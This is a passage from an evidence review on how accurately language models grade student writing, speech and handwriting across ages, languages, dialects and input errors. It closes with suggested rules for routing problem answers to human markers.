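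Even a gap of that size might be unrelated to age, because each key stage had only four questions. Henkel and colleagues also removed blank answers and those identical to the model answer, so the figures cover only answers that needed some judgement. In the same team's earlier work on reading questions for fourth-graders, GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.95, and human raters had almost the same. Those pupils were younger than most in the later study, yet GPT-4 marked their work more accurately, probably because the answers were easier to judge.

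*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested several models on Estonian exam essays from grades 9 and 12 and also found better results for the younger group. The models' scores fell within the human graders' range more often in grade 9. The lowest average error was 2.66 points in grade 9 and 3.35 in grade 12, on a 27-point scale. The two grades sat different exams, so the grade 12 essays may have been harder to mark.

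The largest body of data on primary pupils comes from No More Marking, a British company reporting on its own service. The service uses comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into a score for each piece. For secondary school, No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that AI judges agreed with 83% of teachers' 133,983 decisions on writing from Years 7 to 9.

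No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* gives results for Year 3 pupils, who are seven or eight. Almost half the schools chose AI judges and the rest used teachers. Both groups had an average score of 493, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 with teachers. A pupil two standard deviations below average would score 415 in the first group and 401 in the second. The AI judges may have compressed the scores, or the teachers' decisions may have been noisier. Because the schools chose their own method, their pupils may also have differed to begin with. The company says it isn't sure why the standard deviations differ.

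About 23,000 of these pupils had taken a similar test in Year 2, judged only by people. No More Marking found that Year 3 scores from AI judges and from teachers both correlated highly with the earlier scores. These correlations are better evidence than the equal averages because they show that the AI judges put individual children in roughly the right order. They do not show whether the AI judges compressed the scores.

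*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, April 2026) adds results from Australian schools. Scores from AI judges rose with age between Years 2 and 6, quickly at first and then more slowly, as the company expected from its earlier research. The curve shows that the AI judges could tell older children's writing from younger children's, but a program that counted words might produce a similar curve. Teachers judged the writing of the Year 1 pupils, the youngest on the curve.

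## Testing a grader on answers in languages other than English

Most of the results so far come from essays in English. A school that teaches in Estonian, or a university that sets exams in Italian, needs to know whether a language model can grade its students' answers as well. Some studies of other languages have found good agreement between language models and human raters, and others have found almost none. But these studies also used different exams, models and rubrics, so language is only one possible reason for the difference.

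### Three languages in one test

A grading test can use different languages for the answer, the instructions and rubric, and any examples in the prompt. For a fine-tuned grader, the training essays take the place of the examples. A teacher might give a model an English rubric, two graded English essays and an answer in Arabic. If the score is wrong, the model may have trouble reading Arabic, or it may be applying a standard it picked up from the English examples.

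Few studies change one of these languages and hold the others fixed. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for the same answers in 23 languages, but translated the rubric along with the answers. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) kept the instructions in English for all 25 languages. The wording of a translated rubric could therefore explain some of the differences found in the first study, but none of those found in the second.

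QWK values from different exams do not show which languages a model grades more accurately. A lower value on a Czech exam than on a Turkish one may only mean that the Czech candidates' scores were closer together, that their raters were less consistent, or that their task was harder to judge.

A stronger design uses the same answers in every language. Professional translators translate each answer, and the model grades every version with the same rubric. Any consistent difference in score must then come from the language or the translation. This works well for short science answers, where marks depend on content, but badly when the rubric covers grammar and spelling, because many mistakes have no equivalent in another language. Estonian has no articles, for example, so a translator cannot reproduce a missing "the".

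To test grading of language quality, researchers need original writing by learners of several languages, with scores on a common scale. The MERLIN collection comes close, with exam texts in German, Italian and Czech that experts placed on the CEFR scale, according to *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (2025). But the texts are spread unevenly across levels, and the German part has 331 at B1 and only four at C2. A much larger collection, UniversalCEFR, has 505,807 texts with CEFR labels in 13 languages. It is listed among the publications of Språkbanken Text, a Swedish language research unit. Even with a shared scale, raters in different countries may not be equally strict.

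### Estonian school-leaving essays

Some of the most encouraging results come from Estonian, which has only about 900,000 native speakers. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, from January 2026, used 781 grade 9 essays and 764 grade 12 essays from a trial exam. Two assessors scored each essay from 0 to 3 in nine categories, for a maximum of 27. Four categories cover content: the title and introduction, the use of source texts, the argument, and the conclusion. The other five are vocabulary, syntax, spelling and word forms, punctuation, and structure and formatting.

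The researchers gave each model the task, the essay and the rubric for one of the nine categories at a time. Their published prompt is in English and includes no sample essays. The table compares the models' total scores with the average of the two assessors. The researchers tested three of the models only on grade 9.

| Model | Grade 9: signed error | Grade 9: absolute error | Grade 9: in human range | Grade 12: signed error | Grade 12: absolute error | Grade 12: in human range |
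|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% | – | – | – |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% | – | – | – |

The "human range" can be wider than the gap between the two assessors' total scores. The researchers added up the lower of the two scores in every category to get the bottom of the range, and the higher scores to get the top. If both assessors gave an essay 18 points but differed by one point in six categories, three in each direction, the range would run from 15 to 21. Even so, the models fell outside it on about a third or more of the essays. The researchers conclude that the models always stayed within the human range, but their results contradict this.

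Another comparison in the study favors the assessors over the models. In some categories, such as vocabulary, the models were about as far from the assessors' average as each assessor was, but each assessor's own score makes up half of that average. If the assessors' errors are independent and equally large, a third assessor would typically be about 1.7 times as far from the average as the original two, so a model that matches the original two is closer to the average than a new human assessor would typically be.

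Students in both grades wrote in Estonian, so language cannot explain why the models did worse in grade 12. The grade 12 exam calls for longer essays, at least two sources and more sustained reasoning, and the assessors' average fell from 16.1 in grade 9 to 13.9 in grade 12. GPT-4.1's average rose from 17.8 to 18.6. It apparently did not apply the higher standard, and a prompt telling it to be less lenient lowered its scores by only 0.4 points.

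The researchers also built simpler graders for the five language categories, using features such as the number of corrections made by Estonian spelling and grammar software. These graders matched or outperformed the language models, with the clearest advantage in punctuation, spelling and formatting. Some of the difference is probably because the simpler graders could give decimal scores, while the language models gave whole numbers.

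### Austrian and Italian essays

Results were poor for Austrian school-leaving exams in German, even though far more text is available to train models in German than in Estonian. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) tested four publicly downloadable models on 101 exams. Each exam had a final grade from one examiner, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (fail).

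Mixtral 8x7B gave nearly every text a 3, and DeepSeek-R1 32B never gave anything better than a 3. Mixtral did not follow the required format in 44 of 101 responses, DeepSeek in 50 and Qwen3 30B in 11, which made those responses unusable. DeepSeek's feedback sometimes included Chinese characters, but only when the feedback was negative.

Llama 3.3 70B always returned a usable response, so Kubesch and colleagues used it for the rest of their tests. Without examples, it matched the examiner's final grade on 20.8% of exams, about what picking one of the five grades at random would give. Adding graded examples and telling the model to reason step by step raised this to 32.8%, but QWK was only 0.23. The highest QWK, 0.48, came from a prompt with one graded exam similar to the one being marked. Llama graded too harshly when the examples ran from best to worst, and too generously when they ran from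 worst to best.

German is probably not the main problem. The exam authority had printed, redacted and rescanned the exams, and errors from converting the scans back into text looked like students' mistakes. The models were also fairly small. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared how 37 teachers and five models rated the same 20 German school essays. OpenAI's models did better than Llama 3 70B and Mixtral, and Llama's ratings clustered around the middle of the scale. The language and essays were the same for every model, so those differences came from the models.

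The weakest results come from Italy. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues tested five models on 67 projects by master's students of psychology (*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, 2025). Each project proposed a way to improve people's well-being in 2,500 to 3,000 words. Two lecturers marked the projects for pertinence, coherence, originality and feasibility, for a total of up to 30 points. QWK was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model, so there was essentially no agreement with the lecturers.

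The narrow spread of marks would have kept QWK low in any case. The human totals had a mean of 26.3 and a standard deviation of 2.17. GPT-4's totals averaged 1.38 points higher, with a standard deviation of only 0.69. Even if GPT-4's scores had correlated perfectly with the human ones, its QWK would have been:

(2 × 0.69 × 2.17) / (0.69² + 2.17² + 1.38²) = 0.42

For Claude 3.5, which gave higher marks and used an even narrower range, the limit was about 0.19. But the actual correlations were also close to zero, so the models did not rank the projects as the lecturers did.

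The human marks may be part of the reason. Gaggioli and colleagues could not measure agreement between the lecturers because nobody had recorded who gave which mark. If the marks did not reliably reflect differences between projects, no grader could have matched them. The rubric also required knowledge of the course. Top marks for originality went to ideas "beyond classroom examples", and a model cannot recognise those without knowing what the class had seen. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 gave every project full marks for pertinence.

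Other research suggests that automated graders can grade Italian essays. Kubesch and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Firoozi, Mohammadi and Gierl tested two BERT-type models on essays in German, Italian and Czech and found substantial agreement with human raters in all three.

### Learners of Turkish and Swedish

Results for second-language writers of Turkish were much closer to those for English. In *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, Aydın, Kışla and colleagues (2025) asked 590 adult learners to write an email complaining about a tour. GPT-4o scored the emails from 0 to 10 using a detailed rubric and no examples. Its QWK with the human scores was 0.72, and its average score was 6.2, compared with 6.1 from the raters. Its scores were nearly as spread out as theirs, so they showed little sign of compression. But on 15% of the emails, GPT-4o's score differed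 from the human score by more than 2.5 points.

Some of that disagreement came from the raters. Only one rater from a team of 20 scored each email, and who the rater was accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap between human and machine scores. If the raters had similar mixes of emails, correcting for each rater's strictness would reduce the standard deviation of the gap from about 1.7 points to 1.4.

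Aydın and colleagues read the emails on which GPT-4o's score differed from the raters' by at least four points. GPT-4o tended to give zero to texts that only partly fitted the task, while raters gave some credit. It also seemed to penalise errors in word forms and vocabulary more heavily than raters did, even when the meaning was clear. This could matter a lot in Turkish, because words are built by adding suffixes whose vowels must match the rest of the word, so a learner can make several mistakes in one word.

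That observation comes from a small number of extreme cases, and GPT-4o was not harsher than the raters on average. It could still have been too harsh on beginners and too generous to advanced learners. Aydın and colleagues published all the emails and scores, so other researchers can check for this.

The main source for Swedish is *Fairness in the Age of Automation*, a doctoral dissertation that Ricardo Muñoz Sánchez was due to defend in Gothenburg on 6 November 2026. It studies systems that assign CEFR levels to learners' essays, mostly in Swedish but also in English and French. Two of its five articles test whether the names that appear in an essay affect the result, an effect that could disadvantage particular ethnic groups or one gender.

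Muñoz Sánchez concludes that the systems seem to rely on features of learner language rather than irrelevant details, but that they are still far too inaccurate for high-stakes use. Placing a writer at the wrong level matters because a language test can affect whether someone may study, work or live in a country, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?* Much of the research behind the dissertation dates from 2024 and includes tests of BERT, so it is weak evidence about how well a recent model grades when prompted.

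### The language of the instructions

The evidence mostly favours English instructions for grading answers in Arabic. In *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?*, Ghazawi and Simpson (2025) used 2,046 answers by students at a Saudi university. Combining English instructions with Arabic content improved performance by about 49% over prompts in a single language. They tested this on only three sample questions, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

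The best large language model in that study, AceGPT, which had been adapted for Arabic, reached a QWK of 0.67, while a smaller BERT-based model trained on answers from the same collection reached 0.88. Ghazawi and Simpson also looked at tokenizers, which often split Arabic words into single letters. A custom tokenizer for Llama 2 cut the average input from 1,532 tokens to 410, but improved agreement with the human marks only slightly. Splitting words into many pieces therefore made grading slower and more expensive but did little harm to accuracy.

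*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) compared English and local-language prompts on four educational tasks in Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. Local-language prompts were rarely better. Across the three tasks other than grading, the models averaged 70.9% in English, 67.8% in Ukrainian and 67.4% in Arabic, but 55.3% in Czech and 49.7% in Telugu. Two models, Mistral Large and Command-A, caused most of the drop in Telugu.

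Machine translation may have made the tasks harder in other languages. Gupta and colleagues read some of the translations and found them harder to follow than the originals. However, *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which has only 25 questions, found that models did no worse on machine translations of international school test questions than on the official human translations.

Gupta and colleagues took machine translations of English sentences, replaced one word in each with a random word, and checked whether the model gave the altered version a lower score. Noticing that a translation of "It is a kind of tomato" has lost its subject is much easier than classroom marking, where the grader must decide how many marks a learner's partly correct translation deserves.

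Models sometimes do better in the original language than in English. In *CulturALL* (2026), they answered questions about local culture correctly 44.5% of the time in the original language and 36.4% of the time in English translation. Translating the question may have removed useful cultural detail. *CulturALL* tested question answering rather than grading, but a grader might have a similar problem with an essay about a local custom. A school can try prompts in both languages on a few dozen answers that teachers have already marked, then compare the errors.

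### The same answer in different languages

Fu and Liu asked five models, including GPT-4o, to judge the same answers in different languages. They treated each language as a separate rater and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among several raters. The average kappa was about 0.3, which looks worryingly low.

The low kappa is less alarming than it looks, because every answer was a correct reference answer. A good judge should accept nearly all of them, and when nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be low even if disagreements are rare. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers to questions about short passages, with a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had a higher kappa, 0.37, but its verdicts matched only about 91% of the time. GPT-4o was less consistent on maths problems, where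 its verdicts matched about 80% of the time.

Combining verdicts from several languages does not reliably solve the problem. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), voting across languages gave unstable results and did much worse than the original judge on two tests.

Zhou and colleagues found a more systematic difference. They had models score professional human translations of chatbot answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 of a point between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1-mini, where the gap was 0.55 or 0.63 of a point depending on the type of question, and in Qwen3-32B, where it reached 1.28.

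Common tests of model judges miss this problem because they only check whether the judge prefers the better of two answers in the same language. Raising every Hindi score by half a point would change who passes without changing any of those preferences. When Zhou and colleagues used the same pass mark for every language, GPT-4.1-mini's pass rates differed by 14 to 20 percentage points between languages, and Qwen3-32B's by 30 to 33.

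These studies tested grading on reference answers and chatbot responses, which is a different task from grading learners' work. A chatbot's answer is usually fluent, while a learner's may have a mistake in every line. The Estonian researchers had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the grade 12 exam and then grade them. It gave 19 of them full marks, but with the same prompt it gave the pupils' essays an average of 18.2 out of 27. If polished answers in a language score half a point higher, learners' answers in that language might gain more, less or nothing.

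### Language, model or task?

The table gives a rough comparison of the differences found in studies that hold most things constant, each as a share of the scale. The language and model rows show the largest difference in average score. The exam rows show how much the model's average signed error changed between grades, because the pupils' own scores differed too. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the language of the rubric changed along with the language of the answers.

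| What changed | What stayed the same | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Language (23 tested) | Chatbot answers, GPT-4.1-mini | 14–16% |
| Language (23 tested) | Chatbot answers, Qwen3-32B | 18–32% |
| Model (5 tested) | Estonian grade 9 essays | 20% |
| Model (5 tested) | Italian psychology projects | 12% |
| Exam (grade 9 or 12) | Estonian, GPT-4.1 | 11% |
| Exam (grade 9 or 12) | Estonian, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% |

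Language can clearly shift scores, but changing the model can shift them by a similar amount. The language figures also compare the two most extreme of 23 languages, so most pairs would differ by less.

A language effect of this kind cannot explain the worst results. Italian was among the lowest-scoring languages in Zhou and colleagues' tests, yet Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 scored the Italian projects well above the lecturers' marks. And if language had changed every score by the same amount, the projects would still be in the right order, but the models got the order wrong. The task and the human marks are more likely causes. In Austria, the choice of models and the quality of the scans probably reduced accuracy more than the German language did.

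The language of an answer may affect grading accuracy more when the model is weak. Gupta and colleagues' results for Telugu varied so much between models that an average across them describes none of them well. GPT-4o did well on Turkish and on grade 9 Estonian, but there is much less evidence on student writing in languages with as little online text as Telugu. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may have narrowed the gaps between languages.

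## Testing a grader on dialect, misspelling, speech and handwriting

### What the rubric measures

Whether a grader should react to unusual language depends on the rubric. A misspelled word should lower the score in a test of spelling and grammar, but not in a science answer whose meaning is clear.

Suppose a science question asks why washing dries faster on a windy day, and a pupil writes, "The wind blos the wet air away so more watter can evaperate." The science rubric gives 1 point for saying that wind carries damp air away and 1 point for saying that more water can then evaporate. A conventions rubric gives 2 points for at most one language error, 1 point for two to four errors, and 0 points for five or more.

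| Version of the answer | Science rubric | Conventions rubric |
|---|---|---|
| As the pupil wrote it | 2 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |
| With the spelling corrected | 2 out of 2 | 2 out of 2 |

A science grader that gives the original answer a 1 is too harsh, and a conventions grader that gives it a 2 is too generous. Correcting the spelling and scoring the answer again tests both graders. The science score should stay the same, and the conventions score should rise by one point.

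This kind of test does not need a human score, which is useful because human raters may be biased too. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* cites a 2018 study by Choi and Cho in which trained raters scored texts with and without spelling errors very differently.

An automated scorer can ignore language errors when the rubric calls for it. *NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations* took essays that 307 eighth-graders wrote about roller coasters and compared human scores with those from PyrEval, a program that looks for science content. PyrEval did not penalise errors such as subject-verb disagreement.

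### Misspelling, grammar and informal wording

Telling a language model to ignore style does not always work. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers, 20 each for maths, programming and essay questions. They then rewrote every answer in three ways, keeping the content the same. Two downloadable models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language. The table shows the average number of points essays lost.

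| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The penalties were also consistent. Llama's 1.90-point penalty had a standard deviation of about 0.45, so most informal essays lost about two points. In maths and programming, only one of the 12 combinations of model, subject and rewriting produced a significant penalty, which was Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths. This may be because a casual tone can make an argument seem weaker, whereas a correct equation is easy to recognise whatever the wording around it.

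Some of the essay penalty may be fair, because slang can make an argument less precise. The original answers were all fairly good, with human scores from 7 to 10, so the experiment does not show how the models grade informal writing by weak writers.

Changing only the form of an answer is difficult. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), typos and simulated scanning errors made a grader less accurate, but swapping words for synonyms reduced its accuracy most. Some of the swaps had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so a lower score was not necessarily a mistake. Huang and colleagues asked a model to add only spelling and punctuation errors to a test answer, but the new version also lost the capital letters at the start of its sentences. Researchers need to read the altered answers before they attribute a change in score to grader error.

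*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, by Walsh and Ivan, found much smaller effects in a test where writing quality should not count. Students read about a situation, such as two friends clashing over how to lead a group project, and explain what they would do. The grader uses GPT-5-series models to identify relevant features, such as signs of collaboration, and a statistical model turns these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test.

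One study changed random characters in 545 responses. The average score was 3.11 for the originals, 2.98 with 30% of characters changed, 2.24 with 40% and 1.70 with 50%. At 30%, a five-letter word has only a 17% chance of staying intact, so this text is far more garbled than almost anything a student would write. But random changes rarely turn one real word into another, as a child does by writing "there" for "their", so the result is weaker evidence about that kind of mistake.

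Simpler wording lowered scores slightly. When Walsh and Ivan had a model rewrite the responses, lowering their average reading level from about grade 10 to grade 3, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.89. The simpler versions were also about 12 words shorter, so they may have lost some content.

The two studies used different models, tasks and scoring methods, so it isn't clear why one grader was so much more tolerant. A school should therefore test the exact grader it plans to use.

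In *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*, Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus (2023) found that GPT-3.5 treated poor writing differently in two university exams. In a data science exam in English, it rated answers in poor English more generously than the teacher did, partly because it could work out what the students meant. In an information systems exam in German, it sometimes lowered its rating because of spelling and grammar. The instructions were in English for both exams.

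This does not prove that GPT-3.5 was biased against German. The exams differed in subject, level and answer length, and the researchers drew these conclusions from reading the model's responses rather than from a controlled test. Schneider and colleagues also argue that a teacher should not have to guess what an unclear answer means, so a model that guesses well may give credit the teacher would withhold.

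### Dialect and grades

A dialect has its own grammar, so a dialect feature is not necessarily a mistake. In African American English, for example, "they be similar" can mean that two things are usually similar. Graders may still require the standard form in a test of standard English, but they have no reason to in a maths test.

Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, collected 394 answers with features of African American English from a US online maths platform. They made a copy of each answer with one feature changed to standard English, and GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4. The originals averaged 1.36 and the copies 1.39. The difference was not significant, and the 95% confidence interval includes a penalty of up to 0.13 points.

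This evidence is reassuring but limited. Most copies still contained other non-standard features or typing errors, so the study does not compare dialect with fully standard English. At least one correction reversed the meaning: the pupil had written that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", and the copy said that anyone could pay more. The width of the confidence interval suggests that the researchers treated the originals and copies as two unrelated groups. Comparing each answer with its own copy would probably make it possible to detect smaller penalties.

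Siedahmed and colleagues then told GPT-4o not to penalise dialect, and also changed the rubric so that an answer no longer needed a complete explanation to earn a 4. Scores rose by 0.34 of a point for the originals and 0.26 for the copies. The researchers suggest that the dialect instruction may have reduced a bias, but the rubric change could have raised everyone's score. Only the extra gain for the originals, less than a tenth of a point, is a plausible sign of a dialect effect.

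Some evidence suggests that essay grading is biased against dialect. Siedahmed and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers added African American English features to an essay. Human raters penalised those features more than bad writing. GPT-4's scores were slightly less biased than the human ones, and instructions about dialect reduced the bias but did not remove it. Newer models need the same test, using essays by people who write in the dialect.

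### Dialect and stereotypes

A larger body of research examines what models assume about people who use a dialect. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten downloadable models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and the researchers measured how strongly each model linked the writers with words such as "reliable" or "shady". They found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects.

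*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had a model rate the writers of matched tweets on personal traits. Writers of the tweets in African American English tended to get lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones. The bias grew when the model saw both versions together. This is a reason to test for dialect bias in comparative judgement, the method No More Marking uses.

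*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training. On average, these models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for text in African American Language than in mainstream English.

None of these studies measured grades. A model that associates a dialect with unreliability might also mark down essays written in it, but a detailed rubric could prevent that. Measuring the size of any grading penalty requires experiments with real answers and a real rubric.

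### Errors in speech transcripts

When a pupil answers aloud, software usually turns the recording into text, and a language model scores the text. A mistake in the transcript can then become a mistake in the score. Researchers usually measure transcripts by their word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Some studies count characters instead. The character error rate is usually lower, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong.

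Children's speech can be very hard to transcribe. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, tested nine speech recognisers on Dutch children. The best overall had a word error rate of 5.54% on clean recordings of children aged 7 to 11, but 70.37% on noisy recordings of third-graders who were learning to read. Noise probably explains only part of the gap, because the researchers had fine-tuned this recogniser on speech from the clean collection, and most of the noisy recordings contained a single word, which gives a recogniser no context.

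A poor transcript can still lead to the right decision. Louw, Sharratt and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children*, recorded four- and five-year-olds telling a story from pictures. The automatic transcripts had character error rates of 28% in Afrikaans and 34% in isiXhosa. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored English translations of both the automatic and the human transcripts. In the table, R² is the share of variation in the human scores that the model's scores explain.

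| Result | Afrikaans, human transcript | Afrikaans, automatic transcript | isiXhosa, human transcript | isiXhosa, automatic transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling score (R²) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Comprehension score (R²) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Correct on whether a child needs help | 89% | 89% | 64% | 64% |

Transcription errors made the storytelling scores less accurate but didn't change the accuracy of the yes-or-no decision. They also don't explain why the model did worse on that decision in isiXhosa, since its accuracy was also 64% with human transcripts. But each test had only 28 children, so a different decision for one child would change the accuracy by almost four percentage points.

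In *K-Function* (2025), which also tested children's speech, better transcripts did bring the scores of Llama 3.1 70B closer to those of experts.

### When a transcript hides mistakes

A recogniser can also make a speaker seem better than they are by writing what they probably meant to say. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested WhisperX, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, on slips of the tongue. WhisperX corrected 81% of the errors in sounds and 43% of the errors in words.

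A speech recogniser that corrects speakers' mistakes helps when the rubric is about content, but it is a serious problem when the rubric covers grammar or pronunciation. In *Spoken Grammar Assessment Using LLM* (2024), Whisper captured what people had said only 46% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a recogniser built for the task. Whisper had corrected the speakers' grammar, which led to larger errors in the grammar scores.

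The speech recogniser with the fewest errors may be the wrong choice. *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (2026) tested five recognisers on English speech by second-language speakers. Whisper Large was the most accurate, with a word error rate of 6.4%. Wav2vec2 Base was the least accurate, at 16.4%, but its transcripts were the best for finding mispronounced words because it corrected fewer of them. *Speak & Improve Challenge 2025* (2024), a competition on learner speech, scores transcripts against what the speaker said rather than a tidied version.

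A transcript also leaves out most of what makes speech fluent. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) scored the fluency of 130 second-language speakers of English. A simple formula based mostly on pauses and speed correlated at 0.764 with the average score from about 80 raters. Adding a language model's judgement of the transcript raised the correlation to 0.818. Marking where each pause fell in the transcript did not help the model.

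Models that process the recording directly avoid transcription, but Uehara reviews research showing that they tend to score too high unless trained for the task.

A test provider could check whether automatic transcription is unfair to people with certain accents by scoring each recording from both a careful human transcript and the automatic one. It could then compare how much the scores change for speakers of different first languages.

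### Handwriting

Many recent models can read a photograph of handwritten work and grade it in one step. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 600 photographed answers from two university courses. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the instructor on 95% of rubric items. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 30% of answers to a question with seven rubric items would have at least one item graded wrongly.

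Misread handwriting caused most of the errors. Levine and colleagues attribute 87% of Gemini's errors to it, but that figure appears to be an average of the five exam questions' percentages. One question produced more than half of Gemini's errors, and misreading caused only 71% of those. If every error counts equally, the share is about 75%.

Gemini gave undeserved credit about 2.5 times as often as it withheld deserved credit. When an image was blurry or rotated, the models sometimes invented text that resembled the correct solution. The prompt could include a reference solution, which may have made this more likely. A student whose photograph is hard to read could therefore get marks for work that isn't on the page.

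A grader can also give a correct grade from a bad transcript. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, 2026) collected 1,334 handwritten solutions to university circuit problems and had experts check the transcripts of 513 of them. Many misreadings didn't change the grade when the grader only had to decide whether a solution was right or wrong, but misreadings did more harm when it had to deduct marks for particular mistakes, such as a wrong unit. A grader that passes a test with right-or-wrong marking may therefore fail with a detailed rubric.

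*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a 2024 test on 252 thermodynamics exams in which GPT-4 graded hand-drawn diagrams less reliably than mathematical derivations.

All of this evidence comes from university maths, science and engineering, so it does not show how well a model reads a seven-year-old's story, where both the letters and the spelling may be hard to make out. A good test would be to type up such stories with the mistakes left in and compare the scores for the handwritten and typed versions.

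### Answers that mix languages

A bilingual pupil may use a Spanish word when the English one doesn't come to mind. *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4o grades such writing, using altered versions of 5,875 ASAP essays by US pupils. Some versions replaced English nouns with Spanish ones, used similar-looking words such as "océano" for "ocean", or mixed the two languages within a phrase, as in "en la Earth". Another version added spelling errors. GPT-4o scored each version from 0 to 100, with instructions to judge content and ignore language errors.

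Meng and colleagues also had GPT-4o score every original twice, to allow for its inconsistency. Compared with that baseline, all four changes lowered scores on average, and larger changes generally lowered them more. Spelling errors had the largest effect. But they could occur in any word, while Spanish nouns could replace only nouns, so the comparison does not show that GPT-4o penalizes misspelling more heavily than Spanish.

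The changes also made scores less predictable, especially for the weakest essays. When 40% of the eligible words were replaced with similar-looking Spanish ones, one weak essay's score rose from 15 to 60 and another's fell from 45 to 0. These are extreme cases. A program also chose the words at random, so real bilingual writing may produce a different result.

### Off-topic, very short and incomplete answers

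Off-topic answers should not get ordinary scores, but a grader can give them respectable ones, so a low score is not a reliable way to find them. Walsh and Ivan created off-topic answers by pairing responses with the wrong questions. When the wrong question tested a different skill from the original, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69, but only 35% of the responses got the lowest possible score. When it tested the same skill, the average was 2.38 and only 13% got the lowest score.

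Repeating an entire response lowered the average score to 2.82. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, a different kind of grader instead raised the score by 0.93 of a point on a six-point scale. Irrelevant text can also have erratic effects. Schneider and colleagues added a false sum and a sentence about a cat to a good answer. GPT-3.5 still rated the answer good with either addition alone, but very bad with both.

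In a very short answer, a single misread word can decide the score. If an answer is blank or cut off, the pupil may have stopped writing or the system may have lost part of the work. Either could have happened with the two truncated TOEFL essays that Gemma 3 overrated. None of the experiments described above tested blank or truncated answers systematically, so a school should include some in its own trial.

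### When to send an answer to a person

A school could start with rules like these:

| Answer | What to do |
|---|---|
| Blank or nearly blank | Have a person check the original page or recording before giving a zero |
| Very short | Have a person check it if one word decides the score |
| Cut off | Find out whether the pupil stopped or the system lost text |
| Off topic | Use a separate check for relevance, and have a person confirm the result |
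| Mixed language | Send it to a marker who reads both languages |
| Unclear image or recording | Ask for a new copy, or have a person mark the original |

Automatic checks can reduce the amount of human review. Lathouwers and colleagues accepted a transcript without review only if it exactly matched the text the child was supposed to read. At least 98.3% of the accepted recordings were correct readings, but the rule accepted only 42% of the clean recordings and 18% of the noisy ones. The rule cannot be used for free answers, which have no set text to match.

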